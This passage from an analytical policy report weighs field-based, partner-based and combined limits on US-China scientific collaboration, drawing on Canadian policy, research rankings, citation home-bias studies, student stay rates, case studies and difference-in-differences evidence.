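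Influenza research is a harder case for ITIF because vaccine makers use the results. Wagner and Simon grade genomics green partly because scientists already deposit sequences in public databases such as GenBank, which makes a restriction ineffective. This is a good answer to ITIF's worry about the sequences, since a Chinese vaccine company can download them whether or not an American helped produce them. The argument is weaker if the partners are also developing a better sequencing machine.

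Different projects would have shown more disagreement. Wagner and Simon rate chemistry green, and they want Americans to seek out Chinese chemists because Chinese institutions hold the top ten places in the Nature Index for that field. But ITIF counts chemicals as a dual-use industry, so a joint project on a new industrial catalyst would probably fail its test.

The partner ban treats all six projects the same way, so it conflicts with Wagner and Simon's grades on three of them whether the partner is Fudan or Peking. It would stop an American laboratory from working with Fudan on the three projects they grade green, such as sharing earthquake alerts, but would let it work with Peking on the three they grade red, such as building a quantum sensor.

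Universities may also discourage work with Chinese institutions that are not on the Section 1286 list. The University of Southern California (USC) warns its researchers about 28 Chinese organizations that have drawn concern in Congress, including Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan and the national gene bank. USC calls work with them high-risk and possibly impermissible, depending on what it involves. The warning is not a federal ban, but a geneticist who reads it may well drop a partner that the Section 1286 list would have permitted.

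The species survey shows why a project can pass a test based on its research field and still fail one based on its partner. Its results are animal counts and habitat maps, which have no obvious military use, but engineers can retrain software that finds elephants in satellite images to find trucks. The risk is slight if the partner is an ecologist who runs the software and larger if it is a remote-sensing laboratory with military clients. Fudan's place on the list leads to the same decision in both cases.

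### Risk varies within a field

The survey is also hard to assign to one field. In Wagner and Simon's table, conservation biology is green, civilian space technology (which includes remote sensing) is yellow and reserved for allies, and AI is provisionally red. They give no rule for a project that spans all three. Applying the strictest grade would bar Americans from working with Chinese colleagues on the elephant survey, but grading by main purpose could let a team develop sensitive software under the heading of ecology.

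The same problem will keep coming up, because scientists in almost every field now use AI. A workable rule would have to separate projects that use a technology from projects that advance it. The 2024 protocol comes close by excluding the "development" of critical and emerging technologies, but a team that adapts an image-recognition program to a new animal is arguably doing both.

Wagner and Simon's table shows how hard it is to sort subjects. It lists "strategic catalysis" as red under chemistry, but catalysis as yellow, with individual review, under chemical engineering. Their discussion of AI places computer vision in yellow, while the table groups it with autonomous targeting as "high-consequence." A research security officer who looked up either subject would find two answers. Expert panels could fix these entries, but the same subject will keep appearing under several headings as long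 as scientific fields overlap.

Some fields have a natural place to draw the line. Wagner and Simon suggest that chip designs below seven nanometers could stay red while older generations become yellow, and an official without a physics degree could apply that threshold. Machine-learning theory has no comparable number. A proof about why large networks learn efficiently might help with medical scans or weapons, or it might have no practical use. Quantum sensing is also hard to divide, because one instrument can serve both civilian and military purposes. A device that measures small changes in gravity can track groundwater or help a submarine navigate without satellite signals.

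Wagner and Simon grade oceanography green and submarine detection red. But Lowey (2025) reported in *Canada's approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence* that an expert panel that studied the subject for the Canadian government found no comprehensive measures for identifying sensitive ocean research. An instruction to exclude sonar would catch a project on submarine detection, but a reviewer still wouldn't know how detailed a map of water temperatures must be before a navy would want it.

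Wagner and Simon are right to propose dividing fields more finely, because it would reduce these errors. But someone would have to read each proposal closely enough to place it in a subfield. With enough subdivisions, a limit by field becomes the project-by-project review that JASON recommended in 2024, and the field's grade mainly determines which proposals need a careful reading.

### Knowledge moves from harmless to military uses

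Karplus, Morgan and Victor considered solid-earth physics a safe field but warned that its discoveries could improve missile guidance. A ballistic missile can navigate without outside signals by measuring its own acceleration, but its instruments cannot measure gravity directly, so the guidance computer has to calculate it from a stored model of Earth's gravitational field. Gravity is slightly stronger near dense rock, and if the model gets these variations wrong, the warhead lands off target. Geophysicists who map the density of the crust improve the same kind of model, even if they only want to understand how mountains form.

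Research in solid-earth physics can be useful for missiles even when nothing in the proposal would show a reviewer the connection. Closing the whole field to collaboration would do more harm than good, however, because it would end a great deal of harmless work, including research that helps explain earthquakes. Joint work adds to the risk mainly when it gives the Chinese side unpublished data, such as gravity measurements from a region it cannot survey.

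Limiting particular data would address that risk more precisely than limiting the field, but the sensitive part varies between projects. In earthquake warning, the readings are harmless, but the design of an advanced sensor might not be. A gravity survey may use an ordinary commercial instrument to collect readings that a missile designer might want. A general rule that agencies may share data but not develop equipment would therefore suit earthquake warning but not the gravity survey.

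Projects also change direction after approval. A battery team may start by studying why a material degrades and end up with a better electrode. An annual review of fields, as Wagner and Simon propose, could miss this because the project would still be in the same field. According to Lowey, the Canadian panel instead favored repeated checks throughout a project. That would catch more changes, but researchers would have to report them honestly, and universities would need staff who understood what the changes meant.

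### Lists go out of date

The Defense Department spent decades trying to keep a detailed list of sensitive technologies current. It started the program behind its Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980, mainly to help officials decide which exports to control. The list had 20 sections on subjects from aeronautics to biological technology, and volunteer experts from government, industry and universities proposed updates.

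In *Defense Technologies* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results. The department aimed to update every section at least once every four years, but nine of the 20 had gone ten years without an update, including sections related to weapons, communications and biological warfare. Export officials did not use the list because they found it too broad and too old, and the Air Force had told its staff in 1996 to stop relying on it.

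Validation of the updates was also weak. GAO interviewed 19 of the 20 defense offices that were supposed to do it. Eight said they lacked the technical expertise, and five received the drafts but never commented. The program counted 30 days of silence as agreement, and its managers took the shortage of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

*Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), GAO's follow-up report, found that the department had updated each section of the list at least once after the first audit, so Wagner and Simon are not quite right that no one has meaningfully updated it since then. In 2011 the department cut the program's budget from $4 million to about $1.5 million and stopped the updates, then took the public version offline. Export officials were consulting their own experts by then, but programs that had built the list into their work, such as one that protects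 weapons from tampering, had to look for substitutes.

This history suggests that Wagner and Simon's annual review would be harder to sustain than they expect, though it concerns exports and so does not show that a field list for joint research would fail. Their scheme has 70 entries and would also rely on experts from outside government. The Pentagon's experts had to specify the exact performance at which a technology becomes critical. Assigning a color takes less work, but that advantage would shrink as panels divided the fields into smaller parts.

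Frequent updates create their own problem, because officials may change a list for reasons unrelated to risk. Wagner and Simon note that the Defense Department cut its critical technology areas from 14 to six in November 2025. Microelectronics and advanced materials lost their own headings because the department was setting its own priorities, not because they had become less risky. A university that treated the shorter list as a guide to safe collaboration would misread it, and could make the same mistake with the White House's removal of clean energy from its list in 2026.

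Partner lists also go out of date, because universities merge and take on military work. But an official can often update a partner list from public records, while judging whether a branch of mathematics has become dangerous requires a mathematician.

### Canada's combination of two lists

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to federal research grants since May 1, 2024. It bars a grant only if two conditions hold, according to the innovation ministry (ISED) page *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*. First, the project aims to advance a sensitive technology. Second, someone working on it under the grant belongs to, or receives money or in-kind support from, an institution whose military or state security ties could endanger Canada.

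The government published a list for each condition. One covers 11 broad technology areas, including AI and life science technology. According to the University of Waterloo, a 2024 version of the other named 103 foreign organizations, which the University of Lethbridge says are in China, Iran and Russia. Every researcher named on an application in a sensitive area must sign a statement of compliance. Only current ties to listed organizations count, so a scientist who once studied at a listed university can still take part.

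The outcome depends heavily on how a rule combines the two lists. The next table uses Wagner and Simon's grades for the six projects and counts provisional red as closed.

| Rule | Projects barred with a listed university | Projects barred with an unlisted university |
|---|---|---|
| Field list alone | 3 | 3 |
| Partner list alone | 6 | 0 |
| Either list is enough to bar a project | 6 | 3 |
| Both lists must apply, as in Canada | 3 | 0 |

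ITIF's proposals come closest to the third rule, since they would close some fields to all Chinese partners and restrict some partners in all fields. Canada's rule is the narrowest. It would let the ecologist work with a listed university if the survey used image recognition without advancing it. The six might fall a little differently under Canada's actual lists. For example, influenza sequencing could count as sensitive if the team were developing a new laboratory method.

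The narrow rule leaves two gaps. It permits quantum sensing research with a highly capable university that is not on the list, which is a version of Atkinson's complaint about Tsinghua. The government partly concedes this gap by advising researchers to look into unlisted partners too. The rule also allows people at a military university to share in publicly funded research on harmless subjects, so it would not satisfy Moolenaar, who objects to the partner itself.

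### How many applications Canada has refused

The Canadian government promised the policy's first-year results for late fall 2025. In July 2026, the latest annual report on ISED's page was still the one for 2023–24, before the policy began, so there is no official count of how many applications have been screened or refused under it. Even a count of refusals would understate the policy's effect, because a researcher who cannot sign the statement will probably not apply.

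Canada has published better numbers for an older policy, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which cover grants with private-sector partners. Applicants describe the risks and how they will reduce them, and funding agencies refer worrying cases to security officials. In the first year, officials reviewed 48 of 1,158 applications and refused 32, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress Report 2021–2023*. Between April 2023 and March 2024, they reviewed 24 of 1,140 and refused four, according to its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*.

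Part of the fall comes from a change in what the government counted. The later figures include ten referrals from a biomedical program, and officials refused none of them on security grounds. In the grant program that the first-year figures cover, refusals still fell from 32 of 48 reviewed applications to 4 of 14.

Applicants may have become better at managing risk, since the share who identified their project's risks accurately rose from 47 to 65 percent. They may also have avoided partners whom officials would have approved. The refusal figures are consistent with both explanations. Researchers had some reason to be cautious, because the early rules gave them little information. Tamer Özsu, who directs a joint laboratory of the University of Waterloo and Huawei, lost four projects in the first round. In University Affairs' *Researchers decry a lack of clarity under national security risk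 assessments*, he complained that researchers lacked the information to navigate the system. Applicants can learn much more in advance from the two lists published in 2024.

Individual review is slow, too. Security officials take ten weeks to review each application referred to them. In the main program, the funding agency met its usual deadline for 74 percent of applications that needed no security review, but only about 14 percent of those that did.

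The Government of Canada's description of the refused projects is more useful for judging a combined test. Officials found that these projects involved both sensitive research and a company with public ties to a foreign state known to target universities. Officials could refuse an application for either reason, but the worst cases had both problems. That supports Canada's decision to require both conditions, although the later figures cover only four refusals and concern companies rather than universities.

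### How the Canadian policy works in practice

No published review has measured whether the policy protects research. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* covers the advisory center that supports universities, and only up to 2023–24. The broadest independent review is the Council of Canadian Academies' *Balancing Research Security and Open Science* (2025). Martha Crago, who chaired its expert panel, told Lowey that "we don't know what works for research security" and called for funding to study it.

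The best account of daily practice is the University of British Columbia's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report*, which covers a meeting held that June. Participants reported that some researchers wrongly believed they could not get a federal grant for any work with a listed organization, whatever the subject, and that others avoided China altogether. Researchers also described ending old collaborations and hesitating to hire graduates of listed universities, even though the policy ignores past ties. Agency officials at the meeting saw less avoidance than a year earlier. They had not yet started checking the signed statements but were about to.

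The evidence is thin, because the organizers compiled it from handwritten notes of what unnamed speakers said. Provincial policies are also possible causes. Alberta paused new partnerships linked to the Chinese government in 2021 and eased the pause two years later, and Ontario has its own disclosure rules. But the misunderstanding is plausible. A list of 103 organizations is easier to remember than the condition attached to it, and Crago said that researchers who make inaccurate declarations are supposed to lose access to further federal grants. An ecologist who is unsure whether a survey "advances" AI can be sure of complying by dropping the Chinese partner.

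Universities can therefore end up treating a combined test more like a ban on listed partners, even if the test is narrow in law. Revising the lists would not correct that. Funding agencies could do more by publishing examples of approved projects with listed universities, and by quickly answering researchers who ask whether a project advances a sensitive technology or only uses one.

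## Who gains from joint research

Many proposals to limit joint research assume that China gains more from it than the United States does. Atkinson, Wagner and Simon all want cooperation to be reciprocal, but they mean different things by "reciprocal", and a project can be reciprocal in one sense but not in another.

### What counts as a fair exchange

The simplest meaning is equal access, where each side opens comparable laboratories, data and field sites to the other. Simon and Wagner used this meaning in their 2025 paper for the Quincy Institute, proposing that partners count instrument hours and days of fieldwork. The data terms of the 2024 protocol use the same idea. Access is fairly easy to check, but equal access can lead to very unequal use. For example, if China offered American students as many university places as Chinese students get in America, most of those places would stay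 empty.

A second meaning of "reciprocal" is equal value, where each side learns about as much as it teaches. Atkinson does not define the word, but he mostly complains that China takes more knowledge than it gives. According to a speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship* (2024), the House Select Committee similarly criticized the Science and Technology Agreement for benefiting China too much. In defense of open research, Issues in Science and Technology's *How Open Should American Science Be?* argues that Americans benefit partly because "we generally learn as much as we teach." Neither side has put a value on the knowledge exchanged, which would be necessary to settle the disagreement.

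Reciprocity can also mean that one country cooperates only as long as the other behaves acceptably. Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, thinks it is a mistake to work with scholars in China as if they were in a free democracy. Moolenaar also bases his case for barring partners on conduct, and would cut off an abusive institution however much Americans were learning from it. But this approach gives the other side an incentive to change only if it knows what it must change. The Section 1286 list does not include reasons for its entries, so a university that wanted to get off the list would have to guess what to do differently.

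Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, published in November 2026, presents the views of experts who disagree about how open the United States should be. Collaboration could make the country both stronger and more vulnerable. For example, an American laboratory might learn a great deal from a Chinese partner that also works for China's navy. This would satisfy someone who cares about whether both sides gain equally, but alarm someone who cares about the partner's conduct.

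### Which country leads in which fields

When the two governments signed their agreement in 1979, the Americans did most of the teaching. The Nature Index suggests how much has changed. It divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper by one American and three Chinese scientists counts as a quarter of a paper for the United States. The table shows the 2025 results, from Springer Nature's *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) and EHangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026).

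| Subject area | Leader | How the lead looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | China | 53 percent of the world total, against 15 percent for the United States |
| Applied sciences | China | Chinese institutions hold the top 31 places |
| Earth and environmental sciences | China | Nine of the top ten institutions are Chinese |
| Physical sciences | China | European institutions hold four of the top ten places |
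| Biological sciences | China | Harvard ranks second |
| Health sciences | United States | Harvard ranks first |
| Social sciences | United States | Nine of the top ten institutions are American |

The gap is widening. According to Nature Asia (2026), China's overall total, adjusted for changes in the size of the index, rose 22.4 percent in a year, while the American total rose 4.2 percent.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) looks at 74 technologies instead of broad sciences. It counts papers from 2021 to 2025 that were among the most cited 10% in their field. China led in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. The United States had narrowly led in the three that China gained, which were natural language processing, genetic engineering and nuclear medicine. ASPI sees a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, meaning that China publishes over three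 times as many of these highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions.

So in most fields, an American scientist who looks for a Chinese partner will find at least an equal. That supports the argument that Americans would learn from joint work, but it is weak evidence about industry. ASPI warns that it measures the intensity of research, not a country's current technological level. Atkinson cites a comparison of ten advanced industries in which China was level or ahead in only two, nuclear power and electric vehicles with their batteries. It was close behind in four, including AI and robotics, and lagged in semiconductors, biotechnology, machine tools and chemicals. Because China dominates chemistry papers but trails in the chemical industry, an American chemistry professor may have more to learn from China than an American chemical company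 does.

### How far to trust the rankings

The Nature Index covers 177 journals and one conference. Its publisher, Springer Nature, chose the newest additions after asking more than 4,000 researchers where they would publish their best work. The index therefore reflects what scientists consider prestigious, and a paper counts the same whether or not anyone uses it. The index leaves out software, patents and engineers' unpublished skills. Springer Nature advises against judging countries' institutions on these figures alone.

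ASPI avoids part of this problem by counting citations, but scientists everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, so having many scientists can raise a country's scores. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. The share of citations that came from the same country was 57.2 percent for Chinese articles and 37.1 percent for U.S. articles.

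Some of that reflects how many papers a country publishes, so Qiu and colleagues subtracted each country's share of the world's papers from its share of the citations to its own work. If scientists ignored nationality, the two shares would be about equal. China wrote about 15 percent of the world's papers, and its share of the citations to its own work was 42.3 percentage points higher. The American excess was 15.9 points. After the team corrected for this home bias, China dropped from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

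Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took more than 44 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of references in each paper and the years the same. They divided the actual rate of home citation by the random one. China's ratio was above 1, so some bias remained, but it had been falling for about 15 years and was comparatively low among the five countries they studied. Two of the three authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ranks first in the Nature Index, but their method is reasonable.

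Much of the disagreement could arise because both measures compare a country's share of the citations to its own work with its share of the world's papers, but one subtracts the second share from the first and the other divides the first by the second. Suppose a country writes 10 percent of the world's papers and supplies 40 percent of the citations to its own work. The excess is 30 points and the ratio is 4. If it later writes 30 percent of the papers and supplies 60 percent of those citations, the excess is still 30 points but the ratio is 2. A fast-growing country can therefore look less biased by the ratio but not by the excess, even if its scientists' habits barely change. Deng and colleagues also point out that the country leading a field will cite itself often because the best work is its own.

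Correcting for home bias would matter most in technologies where the two countries are close. It is less likely to reverse China's lead in those where it publishes three times as much as any other country.

### Who would learn from whom about electric vehicles

If Atkinson is right that China is level or ahead in electric vehicles, American engineers would probably learn at least as much from shared research as they taught. If the test is equal value to both countries, this looks like one of the better fields to keep open, but it is his standard example of a field to close.

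The history of the lithium iron phosphate battery helps to explain why. John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas published the use of the material in rechargeable batteries in 1997. An American company, A123, built a business on it, went bankrupt in 2012 and sold most of its assets to a Chinese firm. Chinese manufacturers learned to make the batteries cheaply and in enormous numbers, and in 2023 Ford announced that it would license technology from one of them, CATL, for a plant in Michigan. China's factories, suppliers and subsidies had turned knowledge first developed in the United States into an industry.

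Joint research could change this balance in two ways. If the Americans learn something that Chinese engineers already know, such as how to coat an electrode evenly at high speed, American carmakers catch up a little and Chinese ones gain nothing. If the partners discover something together, both countries get it at once, but the one with more factories can use it more. If a discovery saves $50 per car, a country that makes ten million electric cars a year saves $500 million, while one that makes a million saves $50 million.

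ITIF's rule against "any assistance" to China covers both cases, so it would probably stop projects in which Americans did most of the learning. ITIF's own goal of strengthening American industry is a reason to keep those projects. But a Chinese partner has little reason to offer them. In July 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring a license to export technology for making the key material in lithium iron phosphate batteries. Beijing evidently thinks it has something to lose by sharing, so a university project would mostly produce new discoveries, which favor the larger industry.

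That makes Atkinson's verdict defensible for research close to production, where one can guess who will use the results and industrial gain should decide whether to collaborate. The verdict is much weaker for a question such as why batteries catch fire, because an answer would protect drivers in both countries and give neither country's carmakers much of an advantage. The further a project is from a product, the harder it is to predict industrial gain, and the more sensible it is to ask instead what each side would learn.

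### Whether basic research spills abroad

Atkinson argues that when the United States pays for basic research, other countries capture most of the benefit, while more of the benefit of applied research stays in the country. He says China gets basic research almost for free because its scientists read American journals, attend conferences and send their students to American universities. In his view, a country that wanted to maximize its own welfare would spend its money on applied research and take the basic results from others.

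The first half of this claim is plausible, since anyone can read a published paper. His evidence for the comparison is mixed. He cites an article on basic research by the economist Mark Funk and a 2008 International Monetary Fund working paper, but the working paper covers research and development as a whole, so it cannot show that basic research spreads more than applied research.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't obviously support a ban on joint basic research. China could still read published results under such a ban, as it could under a ban on listed partners. Joint projects also get China to pay for part of the work, which it can afford. Atkinson reports that China spent $1.03 trillion on research and development in 2024, slightly more than the United States after adjusting for prices. Someone who dislikes free riding should want China to pay for more basic research and publish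 the results.

The claim that the benefits of applied research tend to stay where people do it is a better reason to be careful with joint applied projects. If the claim is true, bringing a Chinese company into the laboratory gives away the advantage that made the work worth funding.

America should also benefit from research published in China, but it seems to make less use of it than China makes of American research. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that the United States shows almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, while China's tendency to cite American research is far greater. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that in chemistry, China's strongest field, Chinese articles got half as many American citations as articles from other countries. According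 to Deng and colleagues, related research found that American scientists cite Chinese papers less even when the quality is the same.

ITIF could take these citation counts as a sign that knowledge flows mainly toward China. They may also mean that Americans are overlooking useful work, in which case a joint project is one of the better ways to find out about it.

China still seems to benefit as well. Wagner compared how often other scientists cite Chinese papers with and without foreign co-authors, on a scale where 1 is the world average for the field and year. Papers with foreign partners scored between about 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. Purely Chinese papers rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 by 2025, which brought them to the world average but did not close the gap. Some of the gap is probably due to selection, because the best Chinese scientists find foreign partners most easily.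 Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?* reports that Chinese researchers now lead 45 percent of the remaining collaborations with Americans, which suggests that they are not simply learning from their American partners.

### Students who stay and students who return

Student exchange is the most lopsided part of the relationship. Chinese enrollment in the United States peaked at about 372,000 in 2019, while only a few hundred Americans were studying in China in 2023. America's gain depends on where the students end up, though the exchange looks like a bad deal for America by the standard of equal access.

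About 80 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States have stayed, according to *America and the International Future of Science*, a 2020 report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. That is consistent with the study Atkinson cites, in which 87 percent of Chinese AI researchers stayed, but not with the survey in which only 43 percent of students intended to stay. The survey, however, asked about plans rather than what people actually did, and it covered students in general, many of whom never expected a research career. The two higher figures mostly describe people who arrived before visas became harder to get, so the next group may behave differently.

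Atkinson accepts that graduates who stay are a net gain for the United States and a loss for China. He is more worried about postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate. Those who earned their doctorates in China often go home and take their new skills with them. The distinction is sensible, but no one knows how many people it affects, because the National Science Foundation doesn't record the nationality of postdocs. His proposal that universities report postdocs' nationality would be useful even to people who oppose his other limits.

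Averages can also hide the effect of a few exceptional scientists, any one of whom could matter more than a great many ordinary ones. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, then returned to China in 1955 and led its missile program. But he went back after the U.S. government had accused him of communism, revoked his security clearance and held him under partial house arrest for five years. His case is therefore at least as strong an argument against driving foreign scientists out as it is against admitting them.

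On outright misconduct, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences cited 154 violations found by the National Institutes of Health. Nine were breaches of confidentiality in peer review, and the rest were failures to disclose foreign ties. The academy suggested comparing these with the roughly 10,000 biomedical scientists with doctorates in the United States who came from China. By that comparison the violations are few, although the agency could count only the ones it found.

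Simon (2026) argues that limits on students would weaken the United States more than China, because American research depends on attracting foreign talent. The stay rates support his argument about doctoral students, but they are much less informative about short visits by scientists who already have jobs in China.

### What China shares and what it keeps

Chinese law makes equal access difficult. The Data Security Law of 2021 created a category of "important data." Since September 2022, anyone sending such data or large amounts of personal information abroad has had to pass a government security assessment. In 2024 the government exempted data generated in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A physicist can now send particle measurements to Chicago without much trouble, but a doctor cannot rely on the exemption to send patient records.

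The rules for human genetic material are stricter. Since 2019, China has barred foreign organizations from collecting it there themselves. They have to work through a Chinese partner, usually with government approval. American databases had long been more open, but in April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred researchers in China from its restricted collections of human data. Both governments now treat such data as a security matter, which leaves scientists in both countries with less to work with.

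China's leaders say openly that they expect cooperation to build national strength. In the 1990s, according to the Quincy Institute, ministries saw foreign technology as a way to modernize industry. Today officials judge international projects by what they add to the country's capabilities, security and influence. The current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, calls for both self-reliance and open cooperation in science. Xi Jinping also called for both at a symposium in April 2026, describing basic research as the "master switch" for technology and urging deeper international exchange in it. The institute describes this policy as "secure openness," and notes that political controls and strict data rules still make foreign researchers hesitate.

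Beijing's view is closer to Atkinson's than to that of most American scientists, because Beijing and ITIF both want to judge a project by what it does for national power. American negotiators therefore shouldn't expect much from appeals to the common good, and should ask for specific data or facilities in return for cooperation. Chinese experts told the Global Times that American restrictions would not deal a fatal blow to Chinese science and could backfire on the United States. They may be right, but Beijing's efforts to keep cooperation going suggest that it still gains something.

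### Three joint projects

Supporters of cooperation often cite the birth-defects study as a success. Spina bifida and related defects were unusually common in northern China, so researchers could test a treatment there with a far smaller study than they would have needed in the United States. Between 1993 and 1995, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University followed about 250,000 pregnancies in a campaign that offered women a daily pill with 400 micrograms of folic acid. Robert Berry and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1999. In the north, the rate of these defects was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no pills and 1.0 among those who took them around the time of conception. In the south, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6.

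The women decided for themselves whether to take the pills, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect. The United States had also recommended this dose in 1992 and ordered manufacturers to add folic acid to flour in 1996, before the results came out. Americans still gained strong evidence that the recommended dose worked. China gained a cheap way to prevent a common disability, and in 2009 it began giving free pills to rural women. China probably benefited more, since it had far more cases to prevent, but no American lost anything. A strict rule that both countries benefit equally could have ruled out one of their best joint projects.

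Influenza surveillance gives Americans early warning of strains circulating in China, which they cannot produce at home. For the 2020–21 season, one component of many American flu vaccines was based on a virus from Guangdong. When a dangerous bird flu called H7N9 first infected people in 2013, Chinese scientists posted its genetic sequences on the day the government reported the cases, so laboratories abroad could start on a vaccine before they had the virus itself. But access depended on politics. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that China had withheld samples of a newer H7N9 strain for more than a year despite repeated American requests. An American withdrawal would make such refusals permanent, so this record is a reason to press for firmer terms on samples rather than end the collaboration.

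The Clean Energy Research Center is the hardest of the three to judge. Its terms were reciprocal. The two countries equally split a planned budget of at least $150 million for the first five years, and the partners agreed on rules for intellectual property before they started. The University of Michigan and Tsinghua University led the work on vehicles. Some American firms still complained that the center helped their Chinese competitors. The complaint fits the battery example, because a country that can build many more cars benefits more from a discovery, even when both countries contribute equal money and have equal rights to it.

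That complaint fits the 2014 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which found that China used cooperation to build its scientific capabilities. The passage Atkinson quoted to the Senate adds that cooperation enabled those capabilities to develop rapidly, and it mentions the transfer of sensitive technology through espionage and other means. The commission was surely right about China's aims, and the Quincy Institute, which favors engagement, gives much the same account of the 1990s.

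The effect of joint projects is harder to establish because, over the same decades, China also vastly increased its own research spending, sent students to many other countries and bought foreign technology. The passage does not separate the contribution of joint projects from the effects of these other efforts. Building capability in China also does not always harm the United States. Chinese engineers who learned to build better batteries became stronger competitors, but Chinese laboratories that learned to track influenza became more useful to American vaccine makers.

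## What limits have done so far

Most research on the effects of U.S. limits covers measures that began in 2018. That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign money or jobs. The Justice Department also started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended in 2022. Neither measure prohibited joint research. The bans that agencies have adopted or proposed since late 2025 are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

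### Joint papers by field

The number of joint U.S.-China papers stopped growing around 2019, although the exact year depends on the database and the subjects. Official U.S. statistics show the first fall in decades in 2020, according to Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023). *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found a sharp drop in 2021. Collaboration on critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations on those technologies in 2016, but in slightly more than a quarter by 2024.

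ASPI also calculates "collaboration intensity", which divides the two countries' joint papers by the geometric average of their total outputs. This measure is drifting back toward its 2005 level, but it falls when China publishes more on its own. If China's output doubled while American output and the number of joint papers stayed the same, intensity would drop by 29 percent. China's output did double between 2018 and 2024, to more than a million papers a year, according to *Discovery* (2026), a report from the federal science statistics agency, NCSES. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) exaggerates when it describes collaboration as at a "historic low", since the United States is still China's largest research partner.

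The fall extends beyond sensitive engineering. In the life sciences, joint papers as a share of American output grew more slowly in 2019 and then declined, while collaboration with other countries did not follow the same pattern. In machine learning, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) linked a fall in the share of international papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American scientists. The best indication that the fall also reached subjects such as ecology comes from *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*. It adjusted for other influences on who works with whom and found that the two countries' tendency to collaborate had weakened since 2015, with consistent patterns across disciplines.

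Wagner found that between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 fields she could analyze. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and 11.5 in neuroscience, but by only 2.7 in engineering. Computer science, materials science and physics also lost relatively little. If American limits had caused most of the decline, dual-use fields would probably have lost the most.

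Wagner's figures, however, cover China's work with every country, and much of the decline comes from growth in China's domestic output. Between 2018 and 2025, China's internationally co-authored papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 a year, but its purely domestic papers rose faster, so the international share fell from 23 to 18 percent. Wagner attributes the steep fall in health fields mainly to the growth of Chinese research. Her results are therefore good evidence that American policy did not single out dual-use fields, but they do little to show that it damaged psychology.

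The decline in life-science papers is also weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, because the NIH investigations targeted biomedical scientists. Investigators looked for undisclosed ties regardless of research subject, so a cancer researcher was as exposed as someone studying dangerous pathogens. A limit that applied only to batteries might not have the same effect on cancer research.

Much joint work continues even in fields where it has become politically difficult. China and the United States collaborated on semiconductor research more than any other pair of countries from 2002 to 2024, with nearly 27,000 joint papers, according to NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026). The next pairs had about 10,000 each. In 2024, 53 percent of American semiconductor papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 17 percent of Chinese ones, so American researchers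 in this field have more to lose from a general decline in international collaboration.

### Three comparisons of scientists

Counts of papers cannot show what would have happened without the limits. Three research teams tried to find out by comparing scientists who had Chinese or American partners with similar scientists who had other foreign partners. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other after 2018. That difference is the effect of the limits if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

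*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers life scientists in the United States. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers American science and engineering more broadly, and *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Main estimates |
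|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 U.S. life scientists who wrote with someone in China in 2010–14 | 78,086 who wrote only with people in other foreign countries | 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers, with 10.1 percent fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 U.S. scientists with at least three Chinese co-authored papers in 2009–13 | 13,685 similar scientists who wrote only with people in other foreign countries | 17.5 percent less federal funding a year |
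| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China who often wrote with Americans and not with Europeans | Researchers in China who often wrote with Europeans and not with Americans | 6 percent fewer citations and about 9 percent fewer papers in top journals |

### The NIH investigations

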